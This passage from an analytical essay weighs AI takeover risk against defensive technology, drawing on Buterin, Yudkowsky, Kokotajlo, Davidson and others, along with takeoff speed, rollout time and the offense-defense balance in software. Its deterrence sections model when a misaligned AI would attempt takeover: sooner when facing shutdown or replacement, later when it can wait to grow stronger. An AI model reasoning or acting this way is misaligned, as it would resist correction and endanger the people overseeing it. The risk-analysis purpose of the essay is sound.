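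Most people would prefer a guaranteed 30 percent share to a 30 percent chance of everything. The paper adds that the AIs might fight instead of bargaining, that misaligned ones might find it easy to kill everyone anyway, and that aligned ones might be less capable and so get a smaller share. The comparison also holds only if the AIs' flaws are independent. If they all share one flaw, a world with many AIs has the same 30 percent chance as a world with one.

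*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) arranges the steps differently. It multiplies the chance that transformative AI arrives by the chance that it takes over, and then by the chance that the takeover is fatal, which can happen in two ways. The paper's most prosperous future occurs only if the AI that takes over is well aligned and corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction. Defenses would reduce the chance of takeover, and halving it would halve both the risk of doom and the chance of that prosperous future. Buterin would probably not mind, because he doesn't want humanity to depend on one dominant AI even if it starts out aligned.

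All of these calculations leave out some risks from AI. The ten-generation model covers only takeover attempts, so a society could have a high r and still suffer badly from misuse or gradually hand control to its AIs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates autonomous misalignment from harmful human use, organizational failure and competitive deployment. These risks may have different causes and need different safeguards, and the paper argues against combining them into "one universal risk equation".

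### Deterring an attempt

The model also treats p and r as independent, but if Buterin is right that likely failure would deter an AI from attacking, a higher r lowers p.

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 1, being caught at 0, and carrying on as it is at 0.3. It gains from an attempt only if its chance of success is above 30 percent. With r at 0.9, its chance is 10 percent, so it doesn't try. Once r is above 0.7, p drops to zero for every AI with these values, however misaligned. If deterrence stopped four out of five misaligned generations from trying, society could accept five times as much misalignment for the same risk.

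Deterrence is much weaker against an AI that has little to lose. If people are about to replace it, it may value the status quo at only 0.05, and it will then try whenever its chance of success is above 5 percent. An r of 0.9 doesn't deter it. An AI with copies running elsewhere might also value a failed attempt at 0.2 instead of zero, in which case it tries above 12.5 percent even if it values the status quo at 0.3. Defenders have to deter the least contented AI, and its decision depends on its own estimate of its chances. An AI that believes it has a 35 percent chance when it really has 10 percent will try, and will probably fail.

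*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models a similar choice over time. In its example, an AI receives one unit of reward in each period, values each period's reward 1 percent less than the previous one's, and has a 1 percent chance per period that people shut it down. Cooperating is worth about 50 units to the AI. Seizing control removes the risk of shutdown and is worth 99 units, minus whatever the AI loses in the conflict. The AI therefore seizes control unless it would lose about 49 units or more in the conflict.

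Saklakov assumes that every takeover attempt succeeds, so his model has no equivalent of r, but one is easy to add. If the AI gets nothing from a failed attempt and loses nothing else from the conflict, it attacks only when its chance of success exceeds 51 percent. That threshold drops to 9 percent with a 10 percent chance of shutdown per period, and rises to 92 percent with a 0.1 percent chance.

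This creates a dilemma for the humans. Saklakov proves that no stable peace exists in his model if the AI loses nothing by attacking, because people who understand this will shut it down first. But the more likely they are to shut it down, the stronger the defenses the AI is willing to attack.

Deals with AIs could ease the dilemma by making the status quo more attractive to them. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Tom Davidson argued that people have an advantage in making credible offers because they can rely on legal institutions, while an AI plotting a takeover is already lying and breaking the law. He added that an AI with easily satisfied resource needs would not require a large share. If a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI, a failed one 0, and a modest, secure share 0.9, it would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were above 90 percent.

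Lukas Finnveden also favored offering deals, but he thought there was less than a 50 percent chance that people would credibly offer AIs a large share of future resources, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. Another participant, Thane Ruthenis, thought that people could neither verify nor enforce a deal with a superintelligence, and that it would betray them once they were no longer useful to it.

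Cappelen and colleagues raise a more general objection in their reply to Rory Svarc, who had pointed out that countries have conflicting goals without destroying one another. They answer that countries deter each other because their powers are comparable, and that humans probably could not deter vastly more powerful AIs. In the model, deterrence can lower p only while r is still substantial, so it strengthens good defenses but does little to make up for failing ones.

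Deterrence may also delay an attempt instead of preventing it. Suppose the AI with a 10 percent chance of success today has a 50 percent chance of lasting another year, by which time it expects a 90 percent chance of success. Waiting gives it a 45 percent chance overall, so it waits. An AI that faces immediate replacement tries early, when people are more likely to survive, while a more secure one waits until it is stronger, as Agent-5 does in AI 2027.

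### Whether surviving early failures makes the last one worse

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present an argument against safety measures in general that starts from this kind of delay. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet above the ground. The chalk would only help her climb higher before she fell, so it is better to refuse and let her break a few bones.

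The argument about AI has four premises:

- A safety failure is certain to happen. The authors define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse people should expect the outcome to be.
- Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time of the first failure.
- People should not do things that they expect to make matters worse.

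If all four premises hold, people should not make AI safer. The paper acknowledges that this sounds absurd, presents it as a puzzle, and asks its critics which premise they reject.

Air filters and vaccine factories are more like padding on the ground than chalk, since they don't make AI more powerful. The authors call this reply mitigation. They don't object to ordinary mitigation unless it encourages people to develop powerful AI faster, but they doubt it would prevent a final catastrophe, because undoing damage takes far more precision than causing it. They concede that handles fixed to the rock might be a great idea. Handles make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down, so she may be safer even though she climbs higher.

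They also object that mitigation may spread out the timing of failures. Suppose that the damage equals the square of the generation in which the failure happens. A failure that is certain to happen in generation five then does 25 units of damage. If the failure is instead equally likely to happen in generation three or seven, the average timing is the same but the average damage is 29.

This works only if damage keeps growing. If generation five could already kill everyone, a failure in generation seven can do no more harm than that, and the average harm falls to 17. In a footnote, the authors accept that if damage has a maximum, their argument applies only up to the point at which a failure might be fatal. They doubt that AI has such a maximum, because it could enslave and torture people forever instead of killing them. But if extinction is the worst case, as it is in Yudkowsky's usual argument,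 postponing it does no extra harm and gives people more years to live.

The first premise is also doubtful for the kind of failure that matters most, because an inevitable takeover is much less plausible than an accident that kills 10,000 people. In the ten-generation model, disaster becomes certain only if people keep building new generations indefinitely and the risk from each does not shrink.

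The more persuasive part of the argument concerns the accidents that safety measures prevent. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe a scenario in which a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Since nothing terrible has happened, nobody halts development, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, the survivors might have banned further research.

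Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne consider a counterexample in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving the village makes the first attack larger, but is obviously the right thing to do. They reply that the case is less clear if losing the village might lead people to protect the town.

The size of this effect depends on how much more people would learn from a disaster than from a narrow escape. Suppose that an undefended accident would have a 30 percent chance of leading to a lasting halt in AI development, a defended one would have only a 5 percent chance, and without a halt the strongest AI would have a 50 percent chance of eventually killing everyone. The risk of extinction would then be 35 percent without the early defenses and 47.5 percent with them. To break even, the defenses would also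 have to reduce the danger from the strongest AI from 50 percent to about 37 percent. This comparison counts only extinction, so it leaves out the people the defenses would save from the earlier accident.

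## Comparing the speed of AI progress with the time defenses need

The ten-generation model counts tries, but defenses take calendar time to build. A filter that arrives in 2031 would not help against a plague in 2030. Whether a society survives a takeover attempt therefore depends partly on takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

Both sides' arguments depend more on an assumption about the speed of AI progress than on any other. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin says that his arguments become more compelling the longer the timelines are, and that defense is unrealistic if one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't strictly need a fast takeoff. But if AI took thirty years to get from human level to superintelligence, people could refit most of the world's buildings and rewrite most of its software in that time,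 and it would be much harder to believe that this made no difference.

### Warning time against building time

Suppose people start work on a defense today, and some months later an AI arrives that could defeat them unless the defense is in place. Those months are the warning time. People first have to work out the defense and then make and install it, and AI can speed up both steps. They are ready in time if

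warning time ≥ (research time ÷ research speedup) + (rollout time ÷ rollout speedup).

AI will probably shorten research much more than rollout, because rollout depends on factories, permits, electricians and people who are busy with other work. The table uses illustrative numbers to show the effect on a defense that would take 12 months of research and 24 months of rollout without AI.

| Assumption | Research (months) | Rollout (months) | Total (months) |
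|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Research 10 times faster, rollout 2 times faster | 1.2 | 12 | 13.2 |
| Research 100 times faster, rollout 2 times faster | 0.1 | 12 | 12.1 |
| Research 10 times faster, rollout 4 times faster | 1.2 | 6 | 7.2 |
| Design finished and half the rollout done beforehand, the rest 2 times faster | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The defenders in the second row finish well within 24 months of the warning but are far from finished after 6. Making the research another ten times faster saves them about one month, while doubling the speed of rollout again saves six. Only the defenders in the last row, who did much of the work before the warning, are ready within 6 months, with little time to spare.

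Another problem with using AI to build defenses is that the same AI speeds up AI development. If people would have 24 months at the present pace, and AI triples that pace, they have 8. The defenders in the second row finish in time only if AI development speeds up by a factor of at most about 1.8. Improving an AI is mostly software and computing, so a fast researcher speeds up a larger share of that work than of fitting a lamp in every classroom.

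Defenders who wait for AI progress to visibly accelerate may also start months late. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI progress with a number, similar to an epidemic's reproduction number, that compares how strongly each improvement helps to produce the next with how quickly further progress gets harder. When the number is above one, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next, and this can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate. If each cycle's gain were a tenth larger than the last, for instance, the gain per cycle would take about seven cycles to double, and an observer could easily mistake the early increases for noise.

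Steady AI progress doesn't guarantee early defenses either. In the discussion of *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, Yudkowsky addressed people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead because AI improves continuously. He asked where he could find the AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built it before the problem appeared.

### How long a lead is too long

Buterin's answer to slow rollout is that the second-strongest AI could install the sensors and filters by 2030. That would require a rollout speedup far above the twofold one in the table, and a second-strongest AI that is not far behind the strongest.

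Kokotajlo agreed with part of this. He thinks a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could prepare countermeasures to any particular attack, such as a plague, and deploy them quickly enough. But he thinks a six-month lead is probably too long, because the stronger AI could use it to find a strategy the defenders hadn't thought of or to sabotage their work. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier even while AI was improving fastest. At least one of them would also need an aligned AI, and he expects alignment work to set a company back by more than three months. If so, companies with aligned AI would tend to be too far behind to defend everyone.

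Davidson disagreed about the six months, replying that such a delay "seems fine" because rolling out physical infrastructure on a large scale takes years, and so does an AI takeover. He also took Buterin's argument as a reason not to merge all AI development into one project.

The two differ partly in what they assume about the attack. For example, defenders who get a capable AI six months after the leader and then need 13 months to prepare are ready after 19 months. If the leading AI needs three years to build a robot army, the defenders have plenty of time. If it needs only six months to prepare a plague, they would have lost even without the delay. The six-month delay changes the result only when the attack takes between 13 and 19 months to prepare.

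Davidson's answer therefore works best against an AI that needs its own industry before it can do without people, as in AI 2027, with its long robot build-up. It works badly against Yudkowsky's scenario of proteins ordered by email, where the attacker needs to build very little.

Kokotajlo's worry also depends on how much the leader improves during its lead. If AI research runs ten times faster than today, six months brings five years of progress at today's pace. The defenders would be like people using the AI systems of 2021 against an opponent with those of 2026. Even enough time to install filters may not help, because filters may not stop the attack such an opponent chooses.

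For now, the leading companies are close together. Between February and early April 2026, four American companies released Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Muse Spark. All four models score between 155 and 157 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organization Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. That satisfies Kokotajlo's three-month condition, at least for public models, but it doesn't show that the companies would stay close during a takeoff. Kokotajlo imagines that in the AI 2027 story the leading companies spend 2028 absorbing, partnering with or crushing their competitors, leaving no second-strongest AI outside their control.

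He challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario ending around 2035, with a page on defensive technologies that people could start on immediately, a page on the point where events diverge from AI 2027, and one to three pages showing how the misaligned AIs fail to take over. He predicted that Buterin would get stuck because, for example, nobody would have the technical ability to build tools that help officials resist the AI's persuasion until 2028, when Agent-5 might already be undermining whoever tried. He later asked Davidson to write a scenario too.

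One LessWrong reader took up the challenge with a story in which a humanoid robot kills a person at home in 2028 and the US government halts development for a while. A struggling AI company then secretly releases an engineered virus, and in 2029 the United States and China agree to a pause, with America supplying drugs and vaccines in return. A reply called the beginning somewhat plausible but said the story became implausible from early 2028, because a misaligned AI clever enough to take over would have no reason to murder people in their homes and get itself shut down. Even if that objection is wrong, the story only weakly supports defensive acceleration, because people survive mainly thanks to a series of public disasters followed by a pause, and the defenses never have to hold against the strongest AI.

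### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

In July 2025 Buterin noted that the length of tasks AI could complete on its own had been doubling about every seven months, which would bring it to the length of a human career in the mid-2030s. More recent measurements show faster doubling. METR, which runs these tests, estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated about four months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). At four months per doubling, Buterin's extrapolation would reach career length around 2030 or 2031.

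A takeoff would be much quicker than this if AI systems took over AI research and each generation sped up work on the next. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which Davidson wrote with Daniel Eth in 2025, argues that this could plausibly happen through better software alone, even if the supply of chips stopped growing. In a follow-up with Thomas Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson modeled what would happen once AI had fully automated AI research, and estimated about a 60 percent chance of fitting three or more years of progress into one year and about a 20 percent chance of fitting in ten or more. A commenter complained that the paper did too little to stress how crude the inputs were, which is a fair criticism of the exact percentages. Still, even a threefold speedup would leave the defenders in the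 second row of the table too little time.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to keep accelerating progress by itself. They distinguish this from automation. Even if AI did all the work of human researchers, progress could still slow down because new ideas get harder to find. They call acceleration self-sustaining if progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labor and training compute.

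The loop runs from better algorithms to better AI, and from better AI back to more effective research. Cunningham and colleagues measure algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power it takes to train an AI to a given level. The loop sustains an acceleration when the product of three quantities exceeds one:

- **The return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year while research effort has also roughly tripled, so they set this to 1.
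- The gain in research effort from more capable AI, for which they found almost no direct evidence.
- **The gain in capability from better algorithms.** They put this at about 6.5, using Epoch's index, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

The threshold is 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15 percent more productive. Equivalently, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency has to produce an AI good enough to double research effort, or the next doubling takes longer.

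To compare this with reality, they used the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, and the benefit at the start of that period was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by only about half. The fourfold figure is also probably too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2 to 4 percent per point over the same 16 points.

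So the loop does not seem to sustain itself yet, but this conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9 percent and the 15 percent threshold suggests. The 9 percent is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would be about 17 percent per point, above the threshold. They also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent if research effort still only triples. But the threshold could also be higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is therefore growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

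A self-sustaining acceleration could also stop. AI might quickly improve the parts of training that are easy to check, such as making code run faster, until progress depends on the parts it can't improve. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Shortages of chips or of money to buy them could also stop the acceleration, as could politics. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

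They also think AI is more likely to accelerate in a narrow set of skills than in everything at once. Software and mathematics would come first, because a computer can check the answers. This would be a problem for defenders, because AI would get much better at finding security holes in software and designing the next AI, but not necessarily at getting equipment into millions of buildings. Research speedup would rise, while rollout speedup would stay about the same.

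Forecasts differ widely, partly because they concern different events. In a METR study from August 2025, superforecasters gave a median 8 percent chance that the growth of effective compute would triple in speed by 2029, and AI experts gave 20 percent. (Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms.) In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated about a 60 percent chance that an AI able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, because a shortage of chips might still keep such an AI from speeding up the growth of effective compute that much.

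Defenders can compare the speed of AI progress with the time they need without knowing whether AI is speeding up its own development. AI can also improve quickly because companies spend more every year, and that shortens the warning time just as much.

### The adaptation buffer

Defenders against misuse get some warning without having to predict a takeoff. The most capable AI systems usually appear first at a few companies, which can limit what users do with them. Cheaper systems that anybody can download catch up later. Helen Toner, a policy researcher, calls the time in between an adaptation buffer. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that governments should use this time to prepare instead of trying to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation permanently.

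Her reason is that reproducing any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anybody with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had similarly argued that controlling who develops AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. It urged governments to reduce the harm expected from a given ability at a given level of spread.

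Epoch's measurements of this buffer refer to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In May 2026 it reported that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index. The gap had been about three months in October 2025, so, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put it, it had widened slightly. Other measurements give somewhat longer buffers:

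- Public benchmarks may flatter open models. *How far behind are open models* compares them with private benchmarks and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. Some private testers may run open models through services that degrade them, though, and this would exaggerate the gap.
- For hacking ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months in October 2026.
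- AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months in hacking, down from 6 to 10, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed systems.

All of these are shorter than the 13 months in the illustration. A defense that people begin only when a dangerous ability first appears would arrive well after criminals could use it. Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Companies can hold back open versions of new abilities for a while, and evaluators can forecast an ability before it arrives. With a four-month lag, evaluators would have to see the ability coming about nine months ahead to give those defenders enough time. (How quickly people patch software matters a great deal for hacking in particular.)

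Toner limits her argument to misuse. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against an AI seeking control, and she is pessimistic about people's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years. The buffer may provide no protection against a takeover attempt, because the dangerous system is the most advanced one, and it is dangerous before anyone has had time to copy it.

A longer lag between AI systems also gives people more time to prepare for terrorists using open models, but makes it harder for the second-strongest AI to protect people from the strongest. This is why Buterin thinks hostility to open models becomes riskier if defense is possible, and Kokotajlo agreed. A four-month lag is uncomfortably short for Toner's purposes and, by Kokotajlo's standard, slightly too long for Buterin's. In AI 2027, the Chinese rival is only two months behind but protects nobody,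 because its AI is also misaligned.

### How long rollouts have taken

The Covid-19 vaccine rollout suggests that the 24 months in the illustration is not pessimistic. Moderna settled on its vaccine design within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Britain began giving an authorized vaccine, made by Pfizer and BioNTech, that December. Governments treated the pandemic as an emergency and spent accordingly, but a year later only a little over half of the world's people had received at least one dose, and in the poorest countries fewer than one in ten had.

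The research speedup would have helped less than the table suggests, because designing the vaccine took hardly any time. Most of the eleven months before the first authorized doses went to trials and manufacturing, and a trial has to wait until enough participants have been exposed to the virus. The research time in the calculation therefore includes a lot of waiting that faster thinking wouldn't shorten.

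Eradicating smallpox took longer still, although the vaccine was more than 150 years old when the World Health Organization intensified its campaign in 1967. The last natural case occurred in 1977.

AI has spread slowly through ordinary businesses. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. If AI has not yet sped up most firms' own work, there is little reason to assume it would quickly double the speed at which they install safety equipment made by others.

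Companies can scale up physical products quickly when they expect to make a lot of money from them. The world's stock of AI computing power has been doubling about every seven months. Filters spreading at that pace would go from 1 percent of buildings to all of them in about four years, and from a quarter of buildings to all of them in a little over one year. However, chip makers started with factories, suppliers and eager customers, and most defenses against rare disasters have few of these.

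The number of people a defense has to reach matters as much as the speed. Buterin makes this point about defenses against persuasion. He thinks the first aim should be to get good tools to politicians, civil servants and programmers, many of whom already consult several AIs. A six-month warning might be enough time to equip a few hundred thousand people, but not to put a filter in every building unless most of the filters were already installed.

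## Judging whether attack or defense wins, with software as the first test

A defense installed in time still has to stop an attacker who has also been using AI. Who wins depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of defensive spending. If an invader needs $3 million worth of forces to beat $1 million worth of defenders, the balance is 3:1 and favors defense. Buterin's program relies on shifting such ratios in the defenders' favor. But the idea comes from the study of ground wars, and a single ratio leaves out a lot.

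### How the balance changes with spending

A ratio of 3:1 need not mean that $6 million would beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe showed in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that the balance can change as both sides spend more. They imagine a country building a wall along its border. Half a wall does little good because attackers go around it, so the second half adds much more protection than the first. They think France might have done noticeably better in 1940 if both sides had spent twice as much, since cost was one reason the Maginot Line stopped where it did.

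They find the same pattern in software. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, each unit of effort finds one flaw at random, and defenders fix every flaw they find. If each side finds 10, the attackers will on average have 9 that the defenders missed. If each side finds 50, the attackers will have 25. At 90 each, the number falls to 9, and at 100 it is zero. More effort by both sides therefore helps the attackers at first and the defenders later.

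The table applies their formula to this program.

| Flaws the defenders find | Flaws only the attackers hold, with equal effort | Flaws only the attackers hold, with ten times the effort | Effort an attacker needs to expect one flaw the defenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 | 2 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 99 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that defenders would have a decisive advantage if their tools found a large majority of the flaws faster than programmers added new ones. That is right if the attacker needs many flaws. But if a program has 100 flaws, defenders who have used 90 units of effort to find 90 of them can still lose to an attacker who uses 10 units and needs only one flaw. The two sides' efforts become roughly equal only when the defenders have found 99.

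The formula also assumes that the two sides find flaws independently, that no new flaws appear, and that defenders fix each flaw as soon as they find it. If both sides use similar tools and so tend to find the same flaws, defenders do better than the table indicates. Defenders do worse if programmers keep adding flaws or if fixes take months.

### Whether new technology shifts the balance

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok doubts that technology changes the balance between attack and defense much. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have not taken over the online economy and defenders have not got rid of hackers. The share of the world's people who die in war each year fluctuates but shows almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, even though armies went from horses to tanks and aircraft.

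Tabarrok offers an explanation in *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance*. If $10,000 worth of drones can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, navies will buy any countermeasure that costs less than the carriers they would otherwise lose. The more value a new weapon threatens to destroy, the more its targets can afford to spend on defending against it.

Critics replied that cannons did make castles obsolete. They also said that deaths in war are a poor measure of the balance, because strong defenses can make a war longer and bloodier, as in the First World War. For AI, a more serious objection is that a temporary advantage can be enough. Societies conquered by stronger neighbors got nothing back when the conquerors' advantage later disappeared. Countries also have some reason not to build weapons that they could not survive themselves, but poisoned air would not deter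 an AI that does not breathe.

Tabarrok's navy has to survive the first attack and have time to buy the countermeasure. His evidence is therefore fairly reassuring about criminals and terrorists, whose victims have usually been able to recover and adapt, but much less informative about an opponent that might win outright.

### An attacker who can choose

According to an essay on the blog The Course Correct, the balance between attack and defense depends on who is attacking whom and what they want, so there is no single balance to shift. A mountainous country might have a ratio of 3:1 in its favor against a neighbor that wants half its territory but only 1:1 against one that wants all of it, because it has too few people to defend everywhere. Defenses can also make other conflicts more dangerous. In the essay's example, a country builds impenetrable walls on its borders. Its neighbor has contagious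 weapons but had never dared to use them because the disease might spread back, and with the walls in place it no longer has that fear.

How hard an attack is for an AI also depends on its goal. An AI needs only one way into one power grid to black out a city, but to kill everyone it has to reach people in every country, including countries whose police and power stations it does not control. Buterin's argument for deterrence relies on how hard that is. Disabling organized opposition, which would be enough for a takeover, is somewhere between the two in difficulty.

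*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) goes through many meanings of "offense-defense balance", including stability, damage, cost and difficulty. It suggests that asking which side the balance favors is probably not very useful, since the aim is to push it further toward defense either way. This is sensible advice for deciding which technology to fund, but it does not help decide how much misalignment a society can tolerate, because a defense that has become twice as good may still be far too weak.

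An attacker can also choose the domain, like the AI in the earlier example that turns to persuasion because networks and public health are well defended. Strong defenses on average are therefore not enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that biosecurity currently favors attackers. If so, perfectly secure software would mostly shift the danger to disease. A better AI may not close such a gap. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable model that cannot easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model.

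The same problem exists inside each domain, because some organizations are much weaker than others. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on companies that are slow to adopt new security, points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result depends on companies investing in defense. A hospital that spends nothing on defense stays in the first row of the table, however much its bank spends.

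The weakest domain decides the outcome only if an AI can take over by succeeding there alone. If a takeover requires three steps, such as disabling the sensors, spreading a disease and persuading the survivors not to resist, and defenders have an independent 50 percent chance of stopping each one, the AI succeeds 12.5 percent of the time. Buterin's reply to AI 2027 treats a takeover as a sequence of steps like this. But in Yudkowsky's illustration, once the AI has its microscopic factory, there is very little left for anyone to interrupt.

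### Methods that nobody has listed

In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Abram Demski objected to the approach of going through biology, hacking and persuasion and finding that each is "far from a slam dunk". He argued that a misaligned superintelligence would probably choose a method better than any specific plan people can think of. Showing that every plan on a human list might fail therefore does not show that the AI would fail.

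This limits r, the chance that society survives an attempt. If there is a one-in-five chance that the AI could find a workable method that no defense covers, r cannot exceed 0.8, and defenses can raise the acceptable probability of misalignment at most fivefold. If that chance is nine in ten, defenses can raise the acceptable probability by only about a tenth. Nobody knows what the chance is, and it surely grows with the gap in ability between the AI and the defenders.

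Some defenses do not depend on knowing the method of attack. An air filter removes particles even if nobody has seen the pathogen before. Backups kept off the network let a company recover its records whichever flaw the intruder used, and a water plant that staff can run by hand keeps working after any kind of hack. Defenders can also guard the things that most methods need, such as laboratories, factories, electricity and large amounts of computing power. Yudkowsky's example relies on commercial laboratories that synthesize DNA to order, and these could refuse suspicious orders. None of this refutes Demski, since the AI might need fewer of these things than people suppose. It does mean that defenders should list effects to withstand and supplies to control, which are probably fewer than the possible plans of attack.

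Software is a good test of these arguments because a program is a finite text, so defenders can in principle find every flaw. For some programs, they can prove mathematically that no input will cause a particular kind of failure. Such a proof covers even attacks nobody has imagined, as long as its assumptions about the hardware and the users hold.

### Buterin's case for secure software

Buterin thinks that cybersecurity strongly favors defense in the long run, and he acknowledges that this is more optimistic than mainstream opinion among very smart people in the field. He describes a common view among the public and professionals that true security is a lost cause, and that people can only patch flaws as they turn up and deter attackers by stockpiling flaws to exploit in return.

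He begins with a downward trend in bugs per thousand lines of code. The trend comes from a survey he had an AI research tool carry out, and it assumes top-quality security techniques, so it is better evidence of what careful programmers can achieve than of what most software is like.

He adds that developers have become better at isolation. They run a program in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can touch, so that a flaw in the program does not give an intruder control of the whole machine. Users then need to trust only the small amount of code that enforces the limits. That code can have flaws too. In October 2026, The Hacker News reported in *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* that the developers of Wasmtime, a program for running untrusted code in isolation, had fixed two such flaws. Still, it is much easier to check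 that small amount of code thoroughly than to check everything that runs in the sandbox.

Buterin's last step concerns AI that finds bugs. If only attackers have a superintelligent bug-finder, he says, they will find lots of bugs. If such tools are openly available, developers will run them automatically on every new version and remove the bugs before release. He expects some flaws to remain because people find it hard to specify what they want a program to do, and others to remain in unimportant software because companies would rather have more features than fewer bugs. He does not think either kind explains how an attacker could gain control of "the thing keeping us alive".

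Attackers must not be the only ones with the tool, and this condition is harder to meet in a takeover attempt than in ordinary crime. The attacker is then likely to be the strongest AI, which almost by definition has the best bug-finder. In that case, Buterin's argument holds only if the defenders find nearly every flaw, because a cleverer attacker has no advantage once no flaws remain. In the table, an attacker with ten times the defenders' effort has 90 flaws the defenders don't know about when they have found 10, but only one when they have found 99.

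Buterin also replies to those who think this is impossible. AI 2027 describes a hundred million superintelligent AI copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed, and he says that if they cannot write code without such flaws, people should reconsider how powerful superintelligence is. That is a fair point against the scenario, provided that the copies writing the code work for the defenders. He adds that hardware needs the same treatment, with factories designed so that people can verify what they produce.

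### What AI can do to a network

The UK AI Security Institute runs simulated attacks in which an AI has to break through a small company network. One of them, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI to complete it from start to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, and it also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulation no AI had finished before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10.

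AISI also measures the length of hacking tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, based on how long human experts take to do them. This is separate from its estimate of about four months per doubling, which was for software tasks in general. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of these hacking tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI cannot say by how much, because Mythos Preview solved AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt, even with a limit on how much text it could process.

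These results show that AI can carry out long attacks by itself, but not that it can defeat a defended network, because the simulated networks had no defenders and the AI started with access to them. Defenders could make a large difference. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), the chance of a breach depends heavily on how quickly defenders detect an intruder compared with how quickly the intruder gets past each layer of defense.

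Suppose a network has six layers and detection and attack are equally fast, so an intruder gets past each layer half the time. If there are 100 independent attacks, the probability that at least one gets through all six layers is about 79 percent. If detection becomes twice as fast, the intruder gets past each layer only a third of the time, and the probability drops to 13 percent. Without the faster detection, the defenders would need nine or ten layers to do as well. Defenders can also slow everything down, for example by locking accounts or requiring a person to approve risky actions. Attackers often move slowly to avoid setting off alarms.

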